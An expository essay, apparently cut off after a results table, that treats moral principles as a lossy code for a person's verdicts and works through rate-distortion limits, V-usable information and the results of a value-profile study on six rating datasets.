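# How much is lost when a person's moral judgments are compressed into a few principles

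## Principles as a lossy code for verdicts

Lossy compression describes data in fewer bits than an exact copy would take, but the data recovered from the description cont some errors. Photographs and recorded music are usually sent this way. A list of moral principles can likewise compress a person's moral judgments. It is far shorter than a record of the person's judgments about particular cases, but anyone who relies on the list alone will sometimes mispredict what the person would judge. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved in 1959 how short a lossy description can be for a given amount of error. We can use the terms of his result to ask what a short list of principles leaves out.

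An invented example fixes the terms. Irene reads a hundred short descriptions of things people have done and marks each one "wrong" or "permissible". Each mark is a verdict, one person's judgment of one case. She, or somebody who has studied her answers, then writes three lines:

- Breaking a promise is wrong, unless keeping it would leave someone badly hurt.
- A lie is permissible if it spares someone pain and costs nobody else anything.
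- Hurting an animal is as bad as hurting a person.

The three lines are a principle set. The encoder is whoever or whatever turned Irene's verdicts into those lines, which could be Irene herself, a researcher following a procedure, or a language model (a program trained to predict text). The decoder uses the lines and a description of a new case to predict Irene's verdict on that case. In recent work the decoder is usually a language model.

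Suppose a man tells his grandmother that he loves the sweater she knitted. The decoder applies the second line and answers "permissible". If a doctor hides a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient distress, the decoder may well answer "permissible" again, while Irene says "wrong". Such a mismatch is an exception to the principle set. The distortion is the average loss over all cases. The simplest loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, which makes the distortion an error rate. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the actual verdict, also takes confidence into account. A decoder that was 99% sure of the wrong answer has a loss of 6.6 bits, compared with 1.15 bits for one that was 55% sure. The rate is the size of the code, which for Irene can be measured as three principles, 37 words, or some number of bits.

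### How many bits a given error rate needs

A bit is the information that rules out half of the probability, as Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain it. An outcome with probability p therefore carries log2(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes. If Irene calls a share p of the cases wrong, the entropy of one verdict is

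H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2 (1−p).

If a person's verdicts are split evenly between "permissible" and "impermissible", their entropy is 1 bit per verdict. It falls to 0.72 bits if 80% are "permissible", and to zero if all of them are, because each verdict is then known in advance.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty a code removes. Write X for the verdict and Z for what the decoder recovers from the code. Then I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains after the decoder has Z. The rate-distortion function combines this with a limit on error:

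R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Z) over all codes whose expected distortion is at most D.

We minimise the mutual information between X and Z because the encoder had to send whatever Z reveals about X, as *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains. Accuracy is handled separately, by the limit D. Some codes with a rate above R(D) meet this limit, but no code with a rate below R(D) can. One can also fix the number of bits and ask for the smallest error. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) gives this inverse under its usual name, the distortion-rate function. It is closer to what people do when they write principles, which is to set a length, such as three lines, and be as accurate as possible within it.

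For two possible verdicts and a plain error rate the minimum has a simple form, and Krishnamachari's shorter derivation takes only a few steps. Let E record whether the prediction missed. Given the prediction Z, learning E and learning X come to the same thing, so H(X|Z) = H(E|Z). Knowing Z cannot make E more uncertain, so H(E|Z) is at most H(E). And an event that happens in at most a share D of cases, with D no more than one half, has entropy of at most H(D). Hence I(X;Z) is at least H(p) − H(D). A code reaches this bound when its errors fall at the same rate D whichever verdict the decoder predicts. So

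R(D) = H(p) − H(D)

as long as D is smaller than the share of the rarer verdict. Beyond that point the rate is zero, because a decoder with no code at all can name the commoner verdict every time.

| Error rate | Bits per case, verdicts split evenly | Bits per case, 80% "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
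| 0% | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The two columns show why an accuracy figure alone can mislead. Reaching 80% accuracy takes 0.28 bits per case if Irene's verdicts split evenly, but no bits if she permits 80% of cases, because always guessing "permitted" would already be right 80% of the time.

In the middle column, the first ten percentage points of improvement take 0.03 bits a case and the last ten take 0.47. The steepness of the curve, log2((1−D)/D), gives the bits needed for a small further cut in error. One percentage point takes about 0.02 bits a case at a 20% error rate, 0.03 at 10%, and nearly 0.07 at 1%. The general shape is not specific to the binary example: R(D) never rises as the permitted distortion grows, and it is convex, so additional bits bring diminishing returns. A person who cares about both size and error can choose a point on the curve by deciding how many bits they would accept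 for a given reduction in error. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) does this for learning systems by minimising the sum of the bits and a multiple of the distortion, with the multiplier expressing the designer's preference.

Encoding verdicts at a given error rate takes more bits when there are more kinds of verdict. For k equally frequent verdicts, the rate-distortion function is log2 k − H(D) − D log2(k−1), which Kostina and Verdú (2011) use in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*. If Irene could also answer "required", and used the three answers equally often, encoding her verdicts with a 10% error rate would take 1.02 bits per case, almost twice the binary figure.

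### Where principles depart from the textbook code

At 0.53 bits a case, a hundred evenly split verdicts need 53 bits for 90% accuracy. Suppose Irene picked her three lines from a printed menu of 64 principles. There are 41,664 ways to pick three, so her choice conveys at most 15.3 bits. By the binary formula, 15.3 bits spread over a hundred cases cannot bring the error below about 27%. Three well-chosen principles could plausibly do better, because the formula assumes that verdicts are independent and that the decoder knows only the overall odds, and neither assumption holds for moral verdicts.

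The decoder reads the case and has a good deal of knowledge about common morality before it sees any principle. Information theorists call such knowledge side information. In the binary example, suppose the decoder can guess 80% of Irene's verdicts by answering as most people would. The encoder then only has to convey where she departs from the common answer, which happens in 20% of cases. If the encoder has access to the decoder's guesses and the departures fall at random, a 10% error rate now requires 0.25 bits a case instead of 0.53. If the departures have a pattern, for instance because most of them concern animals, a single line can describe it, and the number of bits falls much further.

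The value of a principle therefore depends on what the decoder already predicts. If it already predicts that everyone thinks cruelty is wrong, adding "Cruelty is wrong" barely improves its predictions, but adding Irene's line about animals improves them a good deal. Researchers can measure this improvement as predictive information, which is the fall in average log loss on new cases when a given kind of decoder is given information about the person.

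The closest formal work to this problem concerns ordinary prompts, with no moral content. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) studies how far a text can be shortened before a language model answers questions about it badly. In the classical theory, an engineer designs the encoder and the decoder together. Here the language model is fixed and only the compressor can be designed, a setting that information theorists had not actively studied. The method measures every possible shortened text by its length, as a fraction of the original, and by the average distortion when the model reads it. The best compressor for a given average length is the solution of a linear program. For each original, it chooses the shortened text with the lowest sum of distortion and length, with length multiplied by a fixed weight. If the original is Irene's record of verdicts,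 the shortened text is her principles and the question is a new case, the problem carries over with little change, except that nobody can list every possible set of principles and test it.

Principles also have to work on cases the encoder never saw, whereas a textbook decoder only has to reproduce the message the encoder was given. Krishnamachari's smallest example keeps the first of two evenly split verdicts and discards the second. The decoder is always right about the first and right half the time about the second, an error rate of 25%, but the code has no bearing on a third. Similarly, a list of Irene's hundred answers is a perfect code for those hundred cases, but it helps with the next case only if the decoder can generalise from it. A fair test therefore uses held-out cases, meaning cases whose verdicts the encoder did not use.

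Processing data cannot add information about its source, a result that Pinkard and Waller present as the data processing inequality. Principles that an encoder writes purely from Irene's hundred verdicts therefore carry no more information about her other judgments than the verdicts do. An ideal decoder would do at least as well with demonstrations, her earlier verdicts shown to it directly, as with the principles. Actual decoders are not ideal, and one may well make better use of a clear sentence than of a hundred examples, but that has to be tested by experiment.

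The other limit comes from writing the code before anyone knows the question. Nagle and colleagues measured the resulting loss using strings of four to ten zeros and ones and seven questions about them, such as how many ones a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. A compressor given the question could keep just the information needed to answer it. The best possible compressor without the question had to keep information for all seven, so its tradeoff between length and accuracy was clearly worse. Of the practical methods they tried, only their own did better than this optimum. It used the question and also allowed more length for harder questions. A set of principles is always written without the question, because Irene writes it before the cases come up.

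Principles must also be readable. Nagle and colleagues point out that their compressed texts need to make sense only to the model, whereas older text-compression methods had to produce something a human could read. Requiring readability can raise the curve but never lower it, because the minimum over readable codes is never lower than the minimum over all codes. The mathematics doesn't capture the benefit of readability, which is that Irene can look at a sentence and object that she never meant that. She couldn't do so with a string of fragments that happens to steer a language model well.

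Finally, Shannon's limit applies to codes that describe very long blocks of verdicts together, but Irene's set of principles covers only her own verdicts. Codes for short blocks need more bits for the same error rate. Krishnamachari works through a code for three verdicts, each with a 30% chance of being "wrong". The encoder has four messages: none is wrong, only the first, only the second, or only the third. For rarer combinations, it sends the nearest message. This is the best four-message code, and it uses 0.67 bits per verdict for an error rate of 8.1%. The limit for long blocks at that error rate is 0.475 bits per verdict.

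For longer blocks the extra rate is roughly √(V/n) times Q⁻¹(ε). Here n is the number of verdicts, ε is the tolerated chance of exceeding the error target, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. V measures how unevenly hard the verdicts are to encode, and in the binary case V = p(1−p)[log2((1−p)/p)]². With 80% of verdicts "permissible", V is 0.64. For a hundred cases, a 10% error target and a 10% chance of missing it, the extra comes to about 0.10 bits, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.36 bits a case. Some people are simply harder to encode than others. Someone who happens to condemn 30 of the hundred needs a longer description than someone who condemns 20, and an average over long blocks hides this. (With an even split V is zero and the penalty shrinks faster as n grows.)

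### Measuring the size of a principle set

The theorems use mutual information, which is the hardest measure to obtain. Computing it requires the probabilities of all the patterns of verdicts that people might have, and of all the sets of principles that the encoder might write for them. These probabilities describe a population and cannot be obtained from one person with one list of principles, so experimenters count something else.

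The number of principles is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to distort. Irene can turn three principles into two by joining her first two lines with a semicolon, and the decoder still receives the same information. Counting words avoids this problem. Nagle and colleagues use a relative measure, the length of the compressed text divided by the length of the original, which suits their purpose of saving computation. It is awkward for principles because the same 37 words count as heavier compression when the original record is longer.

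A language model gives a finer measure. It assigns a probability to each next word, and a text with probability q takes −log2 q bits to encode. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave Irene's 37 words were one in sixteen, her principle set would take 148 bits. The same three lines take 15.3 bits when she picks them from the menu of 64. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the size of a message depends on which other messages the reader thought possible.

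Averaged over people, the length in bits under any language model is at least the entropy of the principle sets, which is at least the mutual information between principle sets and verdicts. Gaps can arise because two people with identical verdicts may phrase the same principle differently, which adds bits but no information about their morals. A platitude that the encoder writes for everybody also adds words without distinguishing anyone. If half of a population accepts white lies and half rejects them, a sentence that reveals only which half a person belongs to conveys one bit, however long it is.

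High mutual information does not guarantee good predictions. Pinkard and Waller note that consistently swapping each colour in a message for another loses no information, but makes anyone who reads the colours at face value score badly. The same would be true of a set of principles with "wrong" and "permissible" exchanged throughout, or one written in a private vocabulary that only Irene understands.

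When a single encoder writes all the lists in an experiment in the same style, the measures of size will mostly rise and fall together. They diverge once an encoder has to keep one of them under a cap. A cap on the number of principles encourages long sentences full of clauses. A cap on words encourages labels such as "Kantian about promises, utilitarian about animals", which is only six words long but relies on philosophy that the decoder must already have read. A cap on bits under a language model encourages stock phrases, because the model assigns them high probability. A curve of accuracy against size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of size the encoder was trying to keep down.

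### Shortness and generality

Shortness and generality are separate properties of a principle, though people often praise them together. A principle is general if it applies to a wide range of different cases. One can estimate generality by coverage, the share of cases in a specified collection to which the principle applies at all. A principle about hospital consent has wide coverage in a set of medical dilemmas but almost none in a set about friendship.

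Making a principle longer can widen or narrow the range of cases it covers. "Never eat veal" is short and specific, while "weigh the effects of an act on everyone it touches, count the worst-off double, and choose the act with the best total" is long and applies almost everywhere. Adding words to "breaking a promise is wrong" can make it cover more, as in "breaking a promise, a contract or a confidence is wrong", or less, as in "breaking a promise to a child is wrong". Each exception added to a code makes it longer, but the code may still cover exactly the same cases.

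Coverage also doesn't measure how much a principle settles where it applies. "Do what is right" applies to every case but doesn't help decide any of them. Suppose a decoder predicts Irene's verdicts with 50% accuracy and could be given one of two principles. The first applies to a tenth of the cases and settles all of those. The second applies to every case and raises the decoder's accuracy from 50% to 55%. Each lowers the overall error rate by five points, so they look equally useful to an experimenter who counts errors. But the narrow principle reduces log loss by 0.1 bits per case, while the broad one reduces it by 0.007 bits, about a fourteenth as much, even if the decoder is perfectly calibrated.

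## Value profiles: scoring a description by what it predicts

Irene and her decoder were invented, but Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) built a working encoder and decoder out of language models in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They tested them on ratings of survey questions, online comments and chatbot conversations. A rating is one person's verdict on one item, such as whether a comment is toxic. The encoder reads some of a rater's ratings and writes a value profile, which is a plain-English list of the values and beliefs that might explain them. The decoder reads the profile and an item whose rating it has not seen, then gives a probability to each possible answer.

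A profile is also a principle set, though usually a less precise one than Irene's three lines. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a profile for a rater of online comments that includes "High tolerance for negativity" and "Focus on intent to harm or direct insult". The decoder has to infer how such a person would rate a particular comment.

### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a message. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encrypted messages to show why this is often the wrong quantity. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the cipher, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it. They instead choose a family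 of predictors, V, and count only the information that some predictor in V can use. For value profiles, V is the set of decoders one can get by fine-tuning a particular language model (training it further on examples of the task).

Keep X for the verdict, and write C for the description of the case and Z for whatever the decoder learns about the person, with ∅ for nothing at all. A decoder f turns Z and C into a probability for each possible verdict. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can reach:

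H_V(X | Z, C) = the minimum over f in V of E[−log2 f[Z, C](X)].

V-information, the formal name for predictive information, is the fall in this loss when the decoder receives Z:

I_V(Z → X | C) = H_V(X | ∅, C) − H_V(X | Z, C).

Xu and colleagues defined the quantity without C, the text of the case. Sorensen and colleagues included C in both terms, so the quantity measures only what Z adds to that text.

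If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, V-information equals the variance of the outcome multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains.

V-information cannot be negative if the family meets a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For every decoder that has no information about the person, the family must also contain one that receives Z and makes the same predictions whatever Z is. The best decoder with Z therefore does at least as well as the best one without it. Estimates can still be negative, because training does not always find the best decoder for people who were not in the training data.

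The data processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Deciphering a message does not increase its mutual information with the plans it describes, but it makes much more of that information usable. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use, so Shannon's theorem still holds. Under either description, a profile could in principle score higher than the ratings it is based on.

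### Two decoders and a subtraction

Nobody can search a whole family of decoders for the best one, so in practice a trained model has to stand in for it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned one copy of a model with the input text and another with an empty string in its place, then compared their log losses on held-out data. Sorensen and colleagues adapt this to people:

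1. Split the raters at random into two halves, training raters and test raters.
2. For each rater, give a random number of ratings to the encoder and hold back the rest, with at least two on each side.
3. Have the encoder write a profile from the ratings it received.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the decoder on the training raters' held-back ratings, showing it the profile and the item. Fine-tune another copy on the same ratings with the item alone.
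5. Let both copies predict the held-back ratings of the test raters, and subtract the average log loss of the copy with profiles from that of the copy without.

The copy without profiles has to be trained too. It learns how the population's answers to each kind of item are distributed, and any decoder uses this knowledge of common opinion. If the trained decoder were compared with an untrained one, the score would also include everything fine-tuning had taught it about the task. The decoder is tested on new raters, so it cannot recall a person from training and has to rely on the profile.

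Demonstrations go through the same procedure. A further copy of the decoder learns to predict held-back ratings from some of the rater's earlier ratings, shown directly. The share of information preserved is then

share = I_V(profile → X | C) / I_V(demonstrations → X | C).

Only the decoder learns here, the reverse of the prompt compression setup that Nagle and colleagues studied. Sorensen and colleagues kept the encoder fixed partly because prompted encoders already worked well and partly to keep the profiles readable. If they had trained both models together, the models could have developed a private code in which, for example, a phrase about honesty meant a taste for sarcasm.

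To check that the words in the profiles kept their ordinary meaning, the experimenters gave Gemini an item, two profiles and the decoder's two predictions, and had it match each profile to its prediction. For the item "Choosing not to get a vaccine", the decoder put 92% on "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty and 94% on "immoral" when it put the collective good first. Gemini matched 80% to 96% of the pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. These were easy pairs, since the experimenters picked the profiles whose predictions differed most for each item. The result makes it unlikely that the decoder reads the profiles as a private code, but it is weaker evidence that a small change in wording has the effect a reader would expect.

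The decoder also makes only one pass over the training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that longer training worsens log loss before it lowers accuracy. In their ten-pass runs on a dataset of sentence pairs, usable information on the test set was at its lowest by the end, although accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models assigned less probability to the right answer well before they switched to a wrong one. A decoder trained for too long would therefore understate how much usable information a profile contains.

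### One bad prediction out of four

Suppose we hold out four of Irene's verdicts. The table shows the probability each decoder assigns to her actual verdict, and its last two columns show how many bits the profile and the demonstrations each save on that case.

| Case | No information | Profile | Demonstrations | Bits saved by profile | Bits saved by demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
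| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.32 | 0.26 |
| Average | | | | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Without information, the loss is one bit per verdict. With the profile, the average loss is 0.87 bits, so the profile provides about 0.13 bits of information per verdict. With demonstrations, the loss is 0.47 bits, so they provide 0.53 bits. The profile therefore preserves about 25% of the information in the demonstrations.

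The whole gap comes from the fourth case. On the other three, the profile does exactly as well as the demonstrations. Suppose the fourth case is the doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis, and the decoder again predicts that Irene would excuse the lie because it spares pain. Her earlier verdicts may have included one on a nurse who kept a similar secret, which the encoder left out of the profile as a detail. Someone who saw only the 25% might wrongly conclude that the profile describes Irene poorly in general, rather than on one kind of case.

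The profile loses less when scored by accuracy. A coin toss gets half the cases right, the profile three of the four and the demonstrations all of them, so the profile keeps half of the demonstrations' gain over a coin toss. Log loss penalizes the profile more because the decoder was confident in its one wrong prediction. If it had given Irene's fourth verdict a probability below about 0.14, the profile's average score would have been negative, even with three good predictions out of four.

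The figures in the last two columns are what Ethayarajh and colleagues call pointwise V-information, the score for a single case:

PVI = log2 (probability of the actual verdict with the information ÷ probability without it).

V-information is the average of this score over all cases. The average cannot be negative for an ideal decoder, but the score for a single case can, and negative scores are useful for finding exceptions. When Ethayarajh and colleagues listed the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar dataset, some were mislabeled. For example, "Cynthia chewed." was marked as ungrammatical and scored −3.5 bits. Similarly, a very low score for one of Irene's verdicts may point to a conviction her profile omits, or to a slip she would correct if asked again.

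A single score can be unreliable, though. Scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on the sentence pairs, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset, which had less usable information. Most of the human datasets that Sorensen and colleagues used have very little usable information about each rating, so an individual low score there may be mostly noise.

Even when a profile keeps a high share of the information on average, the loss can also be concentrated in certain cases. In a hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of usable information about the label in the full text of a post. After they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, or 68%. A model that relies on those words does well on average, but the researchers warn that it may miss subtler hate speech. Finding out what a profile has lost therefore requires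 looking at the cases as well as the percentage.

### Results on six datasets

Sorensen and colleagues compared three encoders: Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller Google models, the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They always used the 9-billion-parameter version as the decoder. They repeated the procedure with five random splits of the raters and averaged the results.

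OpinionQA contains American survey answers, mostly on politics. Raters judged the toxicity of online comments in the hate-speech dataset and of chatbot conversations in DICES. ValuePrism contains moral judgments of actions. In Habermas-Likert, British raters gave opinions about policy on a seven-point scale. In PRISM, people chose between chatbot answers. The third column gives the predictive information in the largest set of demonstrations, converted from natural units to bits, and the last three give the share of that information that each encoder's profiles preserved.

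| Dataset | Raters / ratings | Demonstrations, bits per rating | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 10,000 / 731,000 | 0.228 | 43% | 76% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 864 / 37,000 | 0.114 | 18% | 33% | 76% |
| DICES | 160 / 65,000 | 0.151 | −14% | −36% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 4,500 / 199,000 | 0.440 | 72% | 78% | 94% |
| Habermas-Likert | 259 / 3,100 | 0.061 | 46% | 56% | 52% |
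| PRISM | 1,400 / 8,000 | 0.013 | 145% | 191% | 220% |

The main finding is that Gemini's profiles preserved over 70% on each of the four large datasets. We can conclude little from the two small ones. PRISM's 220% is the ratio of 0.029 bits to 0.013, and both numbers are within the noise, so it is weak evidence that a summary can be more usable than the ratings behind it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates. For typical families of predictors, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many ratings would only halve it. In practice, extra ratings help less than that when many of them come from the same few people.

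This also bears on the negative scores for DICES. Half of its 160 raters were in the training set, so the decoder had only 80 people to learn from, and it may have picked up associations between phrases and ratings that did not hold for the other 80. The profiles also differ by model. In the printed samples for DICES, Gemma 2 27B often wrote lines that nearly anyone would accept, and one of its profiles reads, in full, "Respect for others". Gemini's samples more often included views on which raters differ, such as "Discomfort with sexual topics" or "High tolerance for rudeness and negativity". A platitude doesn't help a decoder predict ratings, and if the decoder has learned to associate it with particular ratings, its predictions are worse than they would be with no profile.

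The percentages compare profiles with demonstrations, but even demonstrations remove only a small part of the uncertainty about a person's ratings. In the three large datasets with human raters, the best set of demonstrations reduced the decoder's log loss by only 14% to 16% compared with having no information about the person. Gemini's profiles reduced it by 11% or 12%. In OpinionQA, for example, accuracy rose from 52.0% without information to 60.3% with the profile and 62.3% with 32 demonstrations. Some of the remaining loss comes from the decoder's limits, and some from people who would rate the same item differently a second time.

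We can also measure a profile by how many of the person's own answers, or demonstrations, would be equally informative. In OpinionQA, one demonstration gave 0.03 bits, four gave 0.12, eight gave 0.17, sixteen gave 0.21 and thirty-two gave 0.23. The curve flattens as rate-distortion theory predicts for a lengthening code. Gemini's profiles also gave 0.17 bits, so a profile was about as informative as eight demonstrations. The equivalent number was between four and eight for hate speech and DICES, and between sixteen and thirty-two for ValuePrism.

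According to Sorensen and colleagues' notes on reproducibility, the encoder received all the ratings set aside for it, while the decoder saw at most the first 32, 16 or 8, depending on the dataset. This conflicts with their description of the profiles and the largest set of demonstrations as coming from the same ratings. The difference is largest for DICES, where each person gave about 400 ratings. The encoder summarised about 200 of these on average, and the score compares that summary with 16 ratings shown directly. Since the decoder was still improving when the number of demonstrations went from eight to sixteen, more demonstrations would probably have given it more information, and the profile's share would then be below 71%. The problem is much smaller in the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, which have roughly 44 ratings per rater.

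### ValuePrism's raters are not people

The highest figure, 94%, is for ValuePrism, the only dataset made up of moral judgments. ValuePrism links actions to the values, rights and duties that bear on them. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, using the judgments based on it that actions are moral, immoral or dependent on context. The 94% therefore cannot be read as the share of a person's morality that fits into a written profile.

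A ValuePrism rater represents a single value, right or duty, so it is far easier to compress than Irene, who cares about promises, pain and animals at once. Much of the difficulty in predicting her lies in how she trades these off, which a rater with only one concern never has to do. Each ValuePrism rater also has a perfect short description, the name of its value, right or duty, and the experimenters tested that name as a profile. It gave the decoder 0.52 bits per rating, compared with 0.44 from 32 demonstrations and 0.41 from Gemini's profile. Adding Gemini's profile to the name raised the score by less than 0.01 bits.

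The comparison is still informative about encoders. Measured against the original name, Gemini's profiles recovered 80% of the usable information, so the encoder does not fully recover a short phrase from examples even when that phrase determines all the verdicts. A person's verdicts may have no such phrase behind them. The results from human raters, between 71% and 76%, are better evidence about people, but they concern politics and toxicity. None of the six datasets tests profiles of real people's moral verdicts on cases like Irene's.

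### The share depends on the decoder

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the amount of usable information depends on the predictor's built-in biases and expressive power as well as on the representation. This dependence can make a ratio of two such quantities misleading. If a weaker decoder extracted less information from the demonstrations in the four-verdict example and gave each verdict a probability of 0.6, the demonstrations would be worth 0.26 bits a case. If it still used the profile as well as before, the profile would still carry 0.13 bits, and the share it preserves would rise from 25% to 49% even though the profile had not improved.

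A stronger decoder could move the share in either direction. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises the lowest achievable log loss, whether or not the decoder has information about the person. But the difference between two such losses need not grow. A better model might find subtler patterns in 32 raw examples, which would lower the share for profiles. It might also infer more from a phrase such as "Focus on intent over impact", which would raise it.

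For decoders with no training on the task, scoring only accuracy instead of log loss would often have changed which one was picked. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more accurate than their base models on five of the six datasets, but the base models had lower log loss on four of the six because their stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. Fine-tuning on the task gave the best results on both measures.

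All the encoders and decoders belong to the Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 families, which date from 2024. Sorensen and colleagues have no reason to think the results are peculiar to these models, but they list tests on other families as future work. Even among these models, the choice of encoder makes a large difference. On hate speech, replacing the smallest Gemma encoder with Gemini raised the share from 18% to 76%, with the decoder unchanged. The "over 70%" figure therefore applies to these particular models, and a better encoder might well exceed it.

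### How long a profile is

The study measures distortion carefully but does not control the rate. The encoder is prompted to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs general enough to apply in other situations. It may speculate as long as the list is exhaustive, and there is no limit on length. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices compare shorter profiles with longer ones. Questions left for future work include how profiles change with the choice and number of ratings used to create them, and how decoders handle conflicting values within a profile.

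The sample profiles vary widely in length. For one OpinionQA rater, Gemini wrote eight short labels, including "Distrust of Power and Institutions" and "Populist Leanings". For another, it wrote about 600 words on 27 beliefs, many of which paraphrase a survey answer. The second profile is closer to a transcript of the survey than to a set of principles, but both count equally towards the 74%. Several Gemma profiles break off mid-sentence, and Gemma's OpinionQA profiles are often shorter than Gemini's. When a better encoder also writes more, a comparison between encoders cannot separate the effect of its insights' quality from the effect of length.

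Some profiles are longer than the record they summarise. One ValuePrism rater had judged two actions, providing homes for the homeless and ending homelessness, to be moral. Each verdict had three possible answers, so the two together contain at most 3.2 bits of information if the decoder already knows the cases. Gemini's profile of this rater listed twelve possible beliefs in more than 200 words. They include utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they do, and a human right to housing, which the profile links to a morality of duties and rights. Both fit the two verdicts, but they would imply different verdicts on evicting one family to house ten. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may support the same ratings, and that the encoder may settle on one arbitrarily. In this case the encoder kept the alternatives in the profile, which leaves the choice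 between them to the decoder.

An experimenter could trace the tradeoff between length and accuracy by having the same encoder write profiles of, say, 10, 30 and 100 words from the same ratings, and scoring each with a decoder trained on profiles of that length. The published figures don't control for length and give only one average score for each encoder and dataset. They do hint that a very short code can carry much of the predictive information in a profile. In OpinionQA, a single multiple-choice answer, the rater's political ideology, gave the decoder 0.13 bits per rating, 78% of what Gemini's profiles gave. But on hate speech and toxicity, all the demographic answers together gave less than 0.01 bits.

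## Shared profiles: prediction with one, two or three bits per person

Sorensen and colleagues put no limit on the length of a profile, but in a further experiment they limited the number of profiles. They assigned each rater a profile from a shared list of two, four or eight, rather than an individual one. They wanted to find common patterns of disagreement and to avoid the privacy risks of inferring a separate profile for every person.

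The experiment can also serve as a test of very short codes. If the encoder and the decoder have the same list, the encoder only has to identify the entry that fits the person. Identifying one of k entries takes at most log2 k bits, which is one bit for a list of two, two bits for four and three for eight. The average is lower when the groups differ in size. Sorensen and colleagues do not count bits themselves, so these figures are calculated here from their design.

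### Choosing the list

The researchers drew 100 candidates at random from the profiles that Gemini had written for individual raters. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Have the decoder read every candidate with every item and give a probability to each possible answer. Store the results in a table.
2. For each training rater r and each candidate v, look up the probabilities of the rater's known ratings and add up the log losses. Call the total L(r, v).
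3. Start with any k candidates as the list. Hold all entries but the first fixed, and try each of the 100 candidates in its place. Keep the one that gives the lowest total loss when every rater uses whichever entry on the list fits them best. Do the same for the other entries, and repeat until a full pass changes nothing or the number of passes reaches a cap.
4. Train a decoder on the training raters' held-back ratings, showing it each rater's shared profile and the item.
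5. Give each test rater the entry with the lowest loss on their own known ratings, and let the trained decoder predict their held-back ratings.

Step 3 looks for the list that minimises the sum, over all raters r, of the smallest L(r, v) on the list.

Almost all the computing goes into the first step. Building the table takes 7,700 runs of the decoder for OpinionQA's 77 questions and 3.1 million for ValuePrism's 31,000 actions. After that, the search only looks up numbers. The table also makes it possible to compare raters who have no items in common, which many clustering methods cannot do. This matters for the hate-speech data, which has only about two ratings per comment (37,000 ratings of 19,000 comments).

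The search replaces one entry at a time because there are too many lists to try them all. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 possible pairs and about 186 billion possible sets of eight. This shortcut does not always find the best list. For example, suppose four people have rated some cases, and the table below gives the total loss, in bits, of four candidate profiles on each person's ratings.

| Candidate | Irene | Omar | Lena | Ravi |
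|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

If the search starts with A and B, Irene and Lena use A, Omar and Ravi use B, and the total is 12 bits. Replacing either one raises the total to 15, because it leaves someone without a profile that fits. The search therefore stops at 12 bits, although C and D together would give 8.

### Results

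The table gives the share of predictive information preserved, again relative to the largest set of demonstrations.

| Dataset | 2 profiles (1 bit) | 4 profiles (2 bits) | 8 profiles (3 bits) | Individual profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

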